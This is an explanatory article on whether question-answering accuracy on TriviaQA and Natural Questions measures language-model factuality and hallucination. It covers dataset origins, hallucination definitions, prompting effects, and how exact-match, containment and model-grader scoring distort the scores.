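# Question-answering accuracy as a measure of language-model factuality and hallucination

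## What the benchmarks test and what hallucination means

Closed-book question answering tests whether a language model can answer factual questions from what it learned in training, without a document or search engine. Researchers usually take the questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and report accuracy, the share of all questions asked that the model answers correctly. Developers have reported both scores for new models for years. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open models, lists them under the heading "World Knowledge". *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon Web Services software library that includes both collections and helps companies choose a model.

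Readers often take the score as a sign of how far they can trust what a model tells them or how seldom it makes things up. To infer from a score of 80% on TriviaQA that a model will tell users a falsehood one time in five, they must assume that it gave a false answer to every question it failed, rather than admitting ignorance on some. They must also assume that the marking was right and that users ask the sort of questions quiz writers ask. Knowing where the questions came from helps in judging these assumptions.

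### Two collections of questions

For *TriviaQA*, the older of the two, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) first collected questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for texts that might contain the answers. They searched Bing for each question and downloaded the top pages, excluding trivia sites. They added Wikipedia articles on the people and things named in the question, then kept only the documents that contained the answer. This left 95,956 question-answer pairs and 662,659 documents. One question describes the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean during the Second World War, and asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film it inspired. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. As in this example, the questions are typically long and full of clues, and the answers are names. About 93% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles.

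Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, takes its questions from real Google searches. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues collected queries of eight words or more that several users had entered within a short period. They filtered out most of the queries that were not questions and kept those for which a Wikipedia page ranked among the top five results. About 50 annotators then reviewed the pairs of question and page, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. An annotator first judged whether the question was sound, then marked a "long answer" on the page, usually a paragraph, and a "short answer" within it if there was one. For the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph on the looks and acting of Lincoln's assassin, and the short answer is "jet-black".

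The public release has 307,373 training examples and 7,830 development examples, which researchers use to check a system while they build it. Google kept another 7,842 as a hidden test set. Annotators found a short answer, or a yes or no, for 36% of the items. They rejected 14% as bad questions, such as those that were ambiguous or asked for an opinion, and found no answer on the page for another 37%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept both groups in the dataset because they considered deciding whether to answer a core part of the task.

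### From reading to recall

Both collections began as reading tests, in which a system received a question together with a document and had to find the answer in the document. Joshi and colleagues report human performance of 79.7% on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, against 40% for the best program they tried. Their human annotator had the documents and was told to decline whenever they lacked the necessary facts, so the 79.7% mostly reflects how often the documents were good enough. It does not measure how well a person would answer from memory, so a model's score of 80% from memory does not show that it matches people at trivia.

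Researchers removed the documents from these tests in two steps. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, wanted systems that could find their own evidence anywhere in Wikipedia, so they made "open" versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA containing only questions and reference answers. For Natural Questions, they kept only the items with a short answer and discarded answers longer than five tokens (the words or word fragments into which software splits text). Because the official test answers were hidden, they used the original development examples as their test set. This left 3,610 test questions for Natural Questions and 11,313 for TriviaQA. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, give the same counts for closed-book testing, and a Natural Questions score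 for a model without documents generally refers to those 3,610 questions.

As a side effect, the conversion removed the questions for which "there is no answer here" was the right response. Every question in the open version has an answer, so a model that declines to answer can never be correct.

Lee and colleagues also pointed out that quiz writers know the answer before they write the question and leave hints that a person who needed the information could not supply, whereas someone who types a query into Google does not know the answer and often phrases the question loosely. This difference remains after the conversion, so TriviaQA is easier to answer from memory than the other set and less like a genuine request for information.

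The second step was to take away Wikipedia too. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this setting "closed-book" question answering, by analogy with an exam taken without books. They took Google's T5 family of language models, trained each further on questions and answers from the collections, and tested it on new questions with no accompanying text. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answered 29.1% of TriviaQA's official test correctly, and the 11-billion-parameter model answered 50.1%. On Natural Questions the gain was smaller, from 25.9% to 32.6%. Bigger models had evidently stored more, and the score became a standard measure of stored knowledge. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, describes the test as a way to quantify the factual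 knowledge in the model's weights.

That purpose is narrower than measuring truthfulness. Roberts and colleagues noted in their conclusion that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Their accuracy figures don't show this, because a realistic-looking wrong answer and an absurd one both score zero.

### Facts, documents and made-up answers

An invented exchange shows what the main terms mean. A traveller pastes a hotel brochure into a chat assistant. The brochure mentions a view of the Eiffel Tower and gives the breakfast hours. The traveller asks when the tower opened, and the assistant replies that it opened in 1899. The traveller then asks whether the room price includes breakfast according to the brochure, and the assistant says that it does. Finally, the traveller asks who owned the building before it became a hotel, and the assistant says it does not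 know.

The tower opened in 1889, so the first reply fails on *factuality*, the agreement of a model's statements with facts about the world. It is also a *hallucination*, a plausible falsehood stated confidently. If the assistant had offered 1899 as a guess that the traveller should check, the date would still be wrong, but the reply would lack the confidence that makes a hallucination dangerous.

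The reply about breakfast fails on *faithfulness*, which is whether a model's statements agree with a text it was given. The brochure lists hours but no price, so it does not support the claim that breakfast is included, even though the claim may well be true. The last reply is an *abstention*, which gives the traveller no information, true or false.

Closed-book accuracy measures little of this. It counts both the wrong year and the honest "I don't know" as not correct. The breakfast error cannot occur, because a closed-book test gives the model no document to be unfaithful to.

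Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given, and treats factuality as a separate matter. In one example, a user asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris Games that answer is false, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a factual error and not a hallucination. In another example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model says Paris. *HalluLens* counts this true answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

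Their distinction is useful to developers because the remedies differ. Fresh documents can correct an outdated fact, while training a model to decline when unsure prevents fabrication without adding any knowledge. Outsiders have more trouble applying the distinction because few people can inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues build their own questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. The user who hears "Tokyo" is misinformed under either definition, so the plainer sense of hallucination, a confident falsehood, is the relevant one for someone using a score to judge how often a model will mislead people. However, "hallucination rates" reported in two papers may measure different things.

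### Base models and chat models

The same score can also describe two different kinds of model. One is a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. Given a lone question, it may continue with an answer, a second question or the rest of an imaginary web page. Testers therefore show it example questions with answers first. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) reproduces such a prompt for TriviaQA, with five questions, each followed by a brief answer ("Golding" for the William who wrote *Lord of the Flies*), and then the test question with the answer left blank for the model to fill in. The experiments in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) used 32 such example pairs, cut off the model's output at the first line break, comma or period, and checked whether the remaining text matched the reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and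 punctuation.

The number of examples in the prompt makes a large difference to a model's score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model's accuracy on Natural Questions was 14.6% with no examples, 23.0% with one and 29.9% with many. The corresponding scores on TriviaQA were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. Gopher's score on Natural Questions rose from 10.1% with no examples to 28.2% with 64. Neither model learned new facts between runs. The examples showed what sort of answer was expected, and the scores reflect this guidance as well as the models' knowledge. A fair comparison of two published scores therefore requires the same number of examples for both models.

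The five examples in the printed prompt also encourage a base model to guess, because each ends in an answer, not "I don't know". A base model that follows the pattern will give a name or a date whether or not it has any basis for one. If the 80% score came from a base model, then about 20 in 100 of its replies to those questions were probably wrong answers rather than "I don't know", leaving marking errors aside.

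A *chat model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It tends to answer in sentences, so a grader that expects a bare phrase can mark a correct answer wrong. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that reasons before it replies. When they required the answer to match a reference exactly, the model scored 36.5% on TriviaQA and 6.0% on Natural Questions. The scores rose to 60.1% and 30.7% when they had a second model pick the answer out of the reply and accepted any phrase that contained a reference answer.

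A chat model may also decline to answer, so 80% accuracy can mean 20 wrong answers in 100 or hardly any. Models don't always decline explicitly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is seven. One model replied that the show never states the exact number, though the character had clearly been there a long time. This reply looks like an abstention because it gives no figure, but it also confidently claims that the information does not exist, which is false according to the answer key. When Haas and colleagues ran an automatic grader repeatedly on replies like this, it gave inconsistent verdicts on whether the model had attempted the question.

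*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a chatbot step that decides, before any reply, whether a prompt needs a web search. After a search, the quality of the answer depends on the pages found and on how faithfully the model used them, and a closed-book test examines neither. In *NanoKnow* (2026), which tested a series of small models on Natural Questions, every model became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A closed-book score may therefore understate how accurate a product with search is in use.

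Both collections date from the late 2010s. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a harder test named SimpleQA, calls them good datasets for their time that are now too easy. Haas and colleagues describe them as saturated, meaning that they no longer tell leading models apart. Ma and Hewitt's figures support this for TriviaQA, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 90.8%, or 91.5% when told to think step by step. On Natural Questions it scored only 57.0% and 58.1%. Those scores seem to leave room for improvement, but an unknown part of the shortfall comes from the answer key and the matching rule, not from the model. Researchers still use the two sets on small models, as in *NanoKnow*. For its finished chat models, *DeepSeek-V4* lists a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA among the knowledge tests and neither of the older collections.

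## Deciding what the score is meant to stand for

People who test a language model on trivia usually want to know how often it will tell them something false. They use the trivia score as a *proxy*, an easy measurement that takes the place of the quantity they care about. This works only if models that score higher on trivia also say false things less often, and there are good reasons to expect that they do.

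### The case for the proxy

A wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. If someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and a model names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse, the winner, the model has both failed a test question and misinformed the person who asked. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this example in arguing that every definition of hallucination assumes some reference for what is true. The reference is the source document for a summary and the real world for a question asked without a document, so the Murakami reply counts as a hallucination.

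Some definitions also require confidence. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, classes a wrong answer given with hesitation as an error, not a hallucination. But models seldom hesitate. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions, 59 of them from TriviaQA, to five open-weight models. When the question was clear, the models attempted an answer 98.3% of the time. They answered 59.9% of the questions correctly and 38.5% wrongly, and only 22.3% of the wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". So for every 100 questions, an accuracy score would record about 40 failures, of which about 30 were falsehoods stated without a hedge. These results may somewhat understate hedging in ordinary chat, because the researchers told the models to answer concisely and did not count words like "likely" as hedges.

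There is a theoretical argument too: a model cannot reliably state a fact that it never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work this out for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that would let a model infer one it has not seen. A fact that occurs only once in the training text could easily not have occurred at all, so the share of facts that occur once gives an estimate of the share that the text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate on such facts is no lower than

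s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. With a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so if s is 20%, a well-calibrated base model will give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

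The theorem applies to models that imitate their training text, and it does not imply that ignorance must always produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. For this reason they reject right-or-wrong scoring as a measure of hallucination, even though their own result gives a reason to expect more false statements from a base model that knows less.

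A model can get a question wrong even when it has learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply a fact when given the passage leading up to it. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, using two phrasings in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when they had the passage. Without it, and without reasoning before they replied, they failed on 25–33%, under a strict standard that required them to do well on all four questions. The difference between lacking a fact and failing to recall it matters to someone who reads the score as a measure of what a model has learned, but hardly matters to someone worried about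 being misled.

A test with reference answers has considerable practical advantages. Schwöbel and colleagues note that it needs human annotation only once, when researchers collect the data, whereas human evaluation requires a new judgment of every reply. A developer can rerun the same questions after each change to a model and compare the results. No team of people could check millions of open-ended conversations, but Calderon and colleagues were able to grade about 4.5 million replies because each question had one known answer and a model could do the grading.

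### Three claims behind one word

People who call accuracy a proxy for hallucination may mean that the more accurate of two models hallucinates less, that accuracy shows whether a change to one model reduced hallucination, or that it gives the rate at which a model will state falsehoods in use. A question-answering score could be good for one of these purposes and useless for another, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy can rank a family by weight and show whether a diet is working but will give everyone the wrong weight.

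To support the ranking claim, researchers need to measure hallucination in many models by an independent method and see whether accuracy ranks them in the same order. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies ideas from psychological testing to language-model benchmarks, describes two relevant requirements. A test should agree with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different things (discriminant validity). In the example from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), mathematics benchmarks should agree with one another more than with benchmarks for other abilities.

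The discriminant requirement is easy to overlook. Larger models do better at most things, so accuracy could rise and hallucination fall across a group of models simply because the models differ in size. That pattern would not help a buyer choose between two models of similar size. Comparing models of about the same general ability is more informative, but it takes some statistical care.

For the claim about changes, the evidence has to show that the change affected how often the model was wrong, rather than the format of its replies or its willingness to answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) explicitly use accuracy as a proxy in this sense and carefully defend this use. They tested whether teaching a model new facts in a late round of training makes it hallucinate about facts it already knew. They trained copies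 of Google's PaLM 2 on question sets with different proportions of unfamiliar facts, then compared the copies' accuracy on a separate test.

Gekhman and colleagues' defence relies on the training and test questions sharing no facts. If the original model could not answer a test question, its copies should not be able to either, because their training did not supply the fact. Any difference between two copies must therefore come mostly from questions that the original could answer. A copy that fails more of these has lost more of the original's knowledge, which is what they mean by hallucination in their study.

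Their results fit this reasoning. When they trained one copy only on unfamiliar facts, its accuracy fell from 37.5% at its best point to 25.8% at the end of training. On the questions that the original model had answered most reliably, the copy's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the drop in the overall score reflected a real loss. But the argument holds only if every copy answers every question. When the researchers instead taught a copy to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar facts, its overall accuracy was about 36%, compared with 43% for the ordinary copy, even though it answered only 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 57%. Anyone using accuracy alone would have concluded that the change had made hallucination worse.

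Gekhman and colleagues could not have read their accuracy score as a hallucination rate, because the original model never produced a correct answer to a third of the test questions. Wrong answers to those questions lowered every fine-tuned copy's accuracy but did not count as hallucinations under the researchers' definition.

A score meant to stand for the rate of falsehoods in use requires the most evidence, because that rate depends on what people ask and how they ask it. *Measuring what Matters* calls a test's relevance to real-world settings ecological validity. To establish it here, researchers would need to sample users' requests fairly and check the replies. The questions made a large difference in the study by Sadi and colleagues, who also put each question to the models with its main subject removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was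 this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

The topic mattered as well. The models got 28.9% of their answers to clear general questions wrong, and 67.2% of their answers to vague questions on specialist topics such as medicine. Across all the clear questions, the best and worst of the five models were about 7 percentage points apart, so in this experiment the choice of questions affected the error rate far more than the choice of model did. Removing the subject from the questions was artificial, and some of the shortened questions are vaguer than anything a user would type, so 67.2% is no better an estimate of everyday error than 28.9%. The error rate for a given group of users could lie between these figures or outside them, and it cannot be determined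 from a fixed set of quiz questions.

### A leaderboard with two scores

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) used the proxy on a larger scale. It compared 20 open models, most of them small by present standards, on 15 tasks, and averaged each model's results into one score for factuality and another for faithfulness. The factuality score covered six tasks: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, a third closed-book question set about less famous subjects, and three tasks in which the model judges statements or picks among answers. The faithfulness score covered the other nine, which included summarising articles, answering questions about a passage and following instructions.

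One of the faithfulness tasks shows how much the two ideas can differ. It uses passages from Natural Questions in which researchers have replaced the right answer with a random one of the same type, such as another person's name. A model gets credit for giving the passage's false answer and none for giving the true answer from memory.

Hong and colleagues compared several base models with versions that had received further training to follow instructions or hold conversations. For the French company Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, they had three such versions:

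| Model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 38.6 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43.3 (+4.6) | 50.7 (−4.7) |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 43.9 (+5.3) | 57.4 (+2.0) |
| Zephyr-7B | 36.1 (−2.5) | 55.1 (−0.3) |

Mistral's own instruction-tuned version gained 4.6 points on faithfulness and lost 4.7 on factuality. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that training a model to follow instructions can involve a trade-off between the two. The other two versions don't support a general rule, since OpenHermes improved on both and Zephyr declined on both. The 4.7-point loss may also overstate the drop in factuality, because it came partly from the question-answering tasks, where a tuned model that replies in full sentences can lose marks for correct answers.

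The table does show that a single "hallucination" score would have hidden important differences. The gain and the loss in Mistral's own version nearly cancel out when averaged, as if the training had changed nothing. In Liu and colleagues' explanation of such results, one score compares a model's output with the world and the other compares it with a document, so a model can improve on one score while getting worse on the other. A company that wants a model to summarise its contracts should therefore not choose one by its TriviaQA score.

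Even the faithfulness score is rough, because Hong and colleagues graded summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary. A faithful summary can score low because it uses different words, and a summary that copies most of the reference but changes a name can score high.

Model size had a more consistent effect. In every model family that Hong and colleagues compared, the larger versions scored higher than the smallest one on both factuality and faithfulness. Between the smallest and largest GPT-Neo models, for example, factuality rose by 4.9 points and faithfulness by 2.2. A ranking of models of very different sizes can therefore mislead, because TriviaQA accuracy would appear to predict faithfulness to documents, which it does not test.

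Hong and colleagues also found that models were better at judging whether statements were true or faithful than at producing true or faithful text themselves. Part of this gap comes from the test format, because random guessing gets about half of a balanced set of true-or-false questions right but almost never produces the name of a film. Other experiments suggest that the gap is not entirely due to guessing. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false justification for it. When shown their false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to answer a question in the reverse direction, but no worse when they picked the reverse answer from a list, where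 a lucky guess was equally likely in both directions.

A model that answers a TriviaQA question incorrectly might still label its answer as false when asked to check it. A product that includes such a check could therefore give users fewer false answers than the model's TriviaQA score suggests. The leaderboard's factuality score averages the two kinds of task, so it does not give the rate of anything a user would encounter.

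### Whether a false answer is a hallucination

Hong and colleagues followed a common practice of treating factual error as one form of hallucination when they put closed-book questions on a hallucination leaderboard. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the two as distinct concepts whose names people sometimes use interchangeably. Bang and colleagues consider this habit harmful and built their *HalluLens* benchmark to keep the concepts separate.

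Bang and colleagues recognise two kinds of hallucination. An *extrinsic* hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the user's input neither supports nor refutes. An example is a model saying that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games. An *intrinsic* hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input, such as a summary that contradicts the article. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people may dispute which authority is right. Bang and colleagues argue that hallucination is different because it is judged against what the model has had access to.

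This definition excludes two kinds of falsehood that a question-answering test would count, namely outdated facts that were correct when the training data were collected and mistakes copied from the training data. For example, if a model has read on many websites that people use only a tenth of their brains and repeats the claim, the statement is false but supported by the training data. Bang and colleagues say that content supported by any part of the training data is not a hallucination. They therefore classify TruthfulQA, a well-known test built around popular misconceptions, as a test of factuality, although other researchers often use it to measure hallucination.

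A patient who acts on a wrong dose is in the same danger whether the model invented the number or took it from a bad web page. An estimate of how often a model misleads people should therefore count the cases that the exclusions remove. The distinction is still somewhat useful to careful readers. If they know when a model's training data end, they can be wary of its statements about recent events, but they have no similar way to anticipate an invented date or name.

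Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, which excludes errors a model makes when it is unsure but has learned to sound confident. Kalai and colleagues treat those errors as central. A reader who asks only whether the model stated a falsehood as fact does not have to choose between these definitions or examine the model's inner workings.

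The definition in *HalluLens* is also stricter than the test that Bang and colleagues run for short answers. They generate questions from Wikipedia pages, have a model grade each reply against an answer taken from the same page, and report what share of the attempted answers were wrong. They don't search the rest of the training data for support. If a model gave a false date that it had picked up from another website, the benchmark would count it as a hallucination, even though it isn't one under the definition. In practice, this part of *HalluLens* is a closed-book question-answering test that takes its questions from text the models have probably seen and counts refusals separately.

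For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the two concepts probably overlap heavily. Kalai and colleagues observe that if the training data contained no errors, every false statement would also be inconsistent with the data, so the definitions could differ only on facts that the data get wrong or that have since changed. The answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, which developers probably included in the training data. Those in TriviaQA come from quiz websites, but most are also titles of Wikipedia articles, so the training data probably cover many of the same facts. The results from Calderon and colleagues support this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had evidently learned nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test, including most of those they failed to recall. A wrong answer about such a fact usually contradicts something in the training data, so it would be an extrinsic hallucination even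 in the strict sense.

Bang and colleagues accept that some factuality tests can also test extrinsic hallucination. The main conditions are that the facts lie within the training data and that the scoring accounts for refusals. They name SimpleQA as a candidate, and found that it ranked models much as their own short-answer test did. Both tests ask brief questions drawn largely from Wikipedia, so their agreement does not show that either one predicts falsehoods in other settings.

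## Grading the answers

An accuracy score depends on the rule for counting replies as correct. Researchers mainly use exact match, containment, or a second language model as a grader. Switching between them can change a score by tens of points even when the replies stay the same.

### Exact match

*Exact match* compares text, not meaning. A program first normalises the reply and every accepted answer by converting them to lower case and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then checks whether the reply is identical to any of the accepted answers.

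Schwöbel and colleagues discuss the Natural Questions item "Who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo", which has the reference answer "the Imperial Family". The reply "The Imperial Family." passes because normalisation reduces both texts to "imperial family". If a chat model instead replies, "The Imperial Palace in Tokyo is home to Japan's Imperial Family.", the program marks it wrong because the normalised sentence still contains other words. The model could pass by giving only the phrase "the Imperial Family", but Schwöbel and colleagues point out that "the Emperor of Japan" is also a valid answer, and it fails however briefly the model puts it.

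Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many correct answers the rule rejects. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the open version of Natural Questions and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answering from memory, once with no examples in the prompt and once with 64. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers using a search engine, without knowing which system produced each one. They disagreed on 202, and a third person settled those.

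| System | Exact match (%) | Human judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR (searches Wikipedia) | 46.5 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² (searches Wikipedia) | 55.8 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT without examples ranked last by exact match, 43 points behind EMDR², the leader. Human judges scored it less than two points behind EMDR², and they ranked InstructGPT with examples first. Over all 12 systems, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.22, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the disagreement came from comparing systems that give long answers with systems that give short ones. For the ten search systems alone, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.63, so exact match is a tolerable way to rank systems that give similarly short answers.

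The 64 examples raised InstructGPT's score by 21 points under exact match but only 4 under human judgment, so the model seems to have learned mainly the expected answer format from them.

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected by the reason for the mismatch. About half (50.3%) had the same meaning as a reference answer but used different or additional words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6% were responses to questions with many possible answers, only some of which were in the answer key. A further 15.0% differed from the reference answer in level of detail, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date when the United States flag gained its 50th star. Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, which no matching rule can fix.

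The problem grew as chat models gave longer answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2024) tested four such models on questions supplied with relevant passages. Exact match accepted 22% of the 961 replies that people judged correct. On the full set of Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.64% on exact match, even though its replies contained on average 59% of the words in the reference answer.

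Telling a model to be brief only partly helps. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, instructed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B to give only a concise answer to questions from three collections, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. People judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected all 26 wrong answers, but it also rejected 48 of the correct ones. Counting every rejected answer as false would have given 74 false answers instead of 26.

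### Containment

A looser rule, known as containment, "answer recall" or "strict recall", accepts any reply that contains a reference answer. It accepts the sentence about the palace being home to Japan's Imperial Family. In the sample from Feng and colleagues, it reduced rejected correct answers from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones.

The rule ignores what a reply says about the matching words, so "The Imperial Family no longer lives there" passes. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the similar word-counting measure they recommend, but add that models usually answer in the affirmative. Very short reference answers can also match by accident. One question asks which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale, and the answer is 8. The wrong reply "Force 9, on the scale Francis Beaufort devised in 1805" passes if the program compares characters rather than whole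 words, because 1805 contains an 8.

Schwöbel and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared seven models. Three models scored well on a measure of how many of the reference answer's words a reply contained, but much worse on the other measures. After reading the replies, the researchers concluded that a person would probably reject many of them.

### The text around a correct answer

Suppose a model answers the palace question with "The Imperial Family lives there. They moved from Osaka, and the palace came through the Second World War undamaged." The family in fact moved from Kyoto, and fire destroyed the main palace building during the air raids of 1945. Containment grading marks the reply correct because it includes the expected answer, even though its other two claims are false.

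Better graders do not necessarily solve this, because most deliberately judge only the fact that the question asks for. The grading instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* include a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. One of the example replies labeled correct adds both daughters' dates of birth. Those dates are right, but the reference answer contains only the names, so the grader would have to rely on its own memory to catch wrong dates. Feng and colleagues tell their grader to ignore errors in details that the question did not ask about. The human judgments have the same limit, because Kamalloo and colleagues judged long replies only on the part that contained the answer.

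Grading only the answer to the question takes less work, because each additional claim would need its own evidence. Adlakha and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly names Ottawa as Canada's capital and then adds its population, which a grader would have to look up.

When accuracy is used as a proxy for falsehoods, ignoring the rest of a response is a more serious grading fault than rejecting a few synonyms. A base model whose output stops after a few words produces little beyond the answer, but a chat model may write a paragraph in which only one name is graded. Its accuracy then measures how often it supplies the requested fact, and this could improve even as the model adds more false detail.

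Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024) used containment in this setting in *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*. They let a base model choose the names, dates and numbers in a chat model's replies, and reported TriviaQA and Natural Questions scores as a measure of reduced hallucination. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.0% on TriviaQA and from 46.4% to 51.9% on Natural Questions. More replies contained the reference answer, but these scores do not measure whether the other names and dates in the replies became more accurate. Jin and colleagues also checked the individual claims in generated biographies, which is a better test of that.

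### Model graders

A *model grader* is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a verdict. It can recognise "the Emperor of Japan" as a fair answer to the palace question. The instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* tell the grader to overlook capitals, grammar and misspelt names, and to allow a margin for numbers, so if the reference is 120k, then 115k is correct and 113k is not. The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The developers read 100 replies with each verdict and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300.

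Even an error rate that low can distort the count of wrong answers when few answers are wrong. In a separate check, the developers had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, but 15 of them were correct. These mistakes lowered the person's measured accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 95.9% to 94.4%, but raised the number of apparent errors by more than a third, from 41 to 56. Leading models score about 90% on TriviaQA, so grading mistakes could inflate their error counts in the same way.

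Agreement between graders and people varied in other studies. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98.0% agreement on factual questions with a single answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a grader accuracy of 92% on short replies and 94% on long ones. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a GPT-4o grader agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 replies and with another on 86.0%.

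Grading errors bias accuracy scores when they mostly go in one direction. On the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader and people agreed 88.3% of the time, but nearly all the disagreements were correct answers that the grader had rejected. People judged 72.0% of the replies correct, while the grader accepted only 62.1%. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, two graders tended to err in opposite directions. Of the errors that changed a verdict, 64% of one grader's were too harsh and 77% of the other's were too generous. A gap between two published scores may therefore come from the graders rather than the models.

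Feng and colleagues compared all three rules on older systems' answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, using people's own fact-checking as the standard:

| Rule | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Containment | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Model grader with reference answers | 19.8% | 2.7% |

The rejection rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose a sample in which about half the answers had been marked wrong by an earlier comparison with the key. The ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact figures. The model grader still rejected a fifth of the correct answers, mainly because they were missing from the list. Feng and colleagues built a grader that also consulted Wikipedia. It rejected fewer correct answers, about 8%, but accepted more wrong ones, about 7%.

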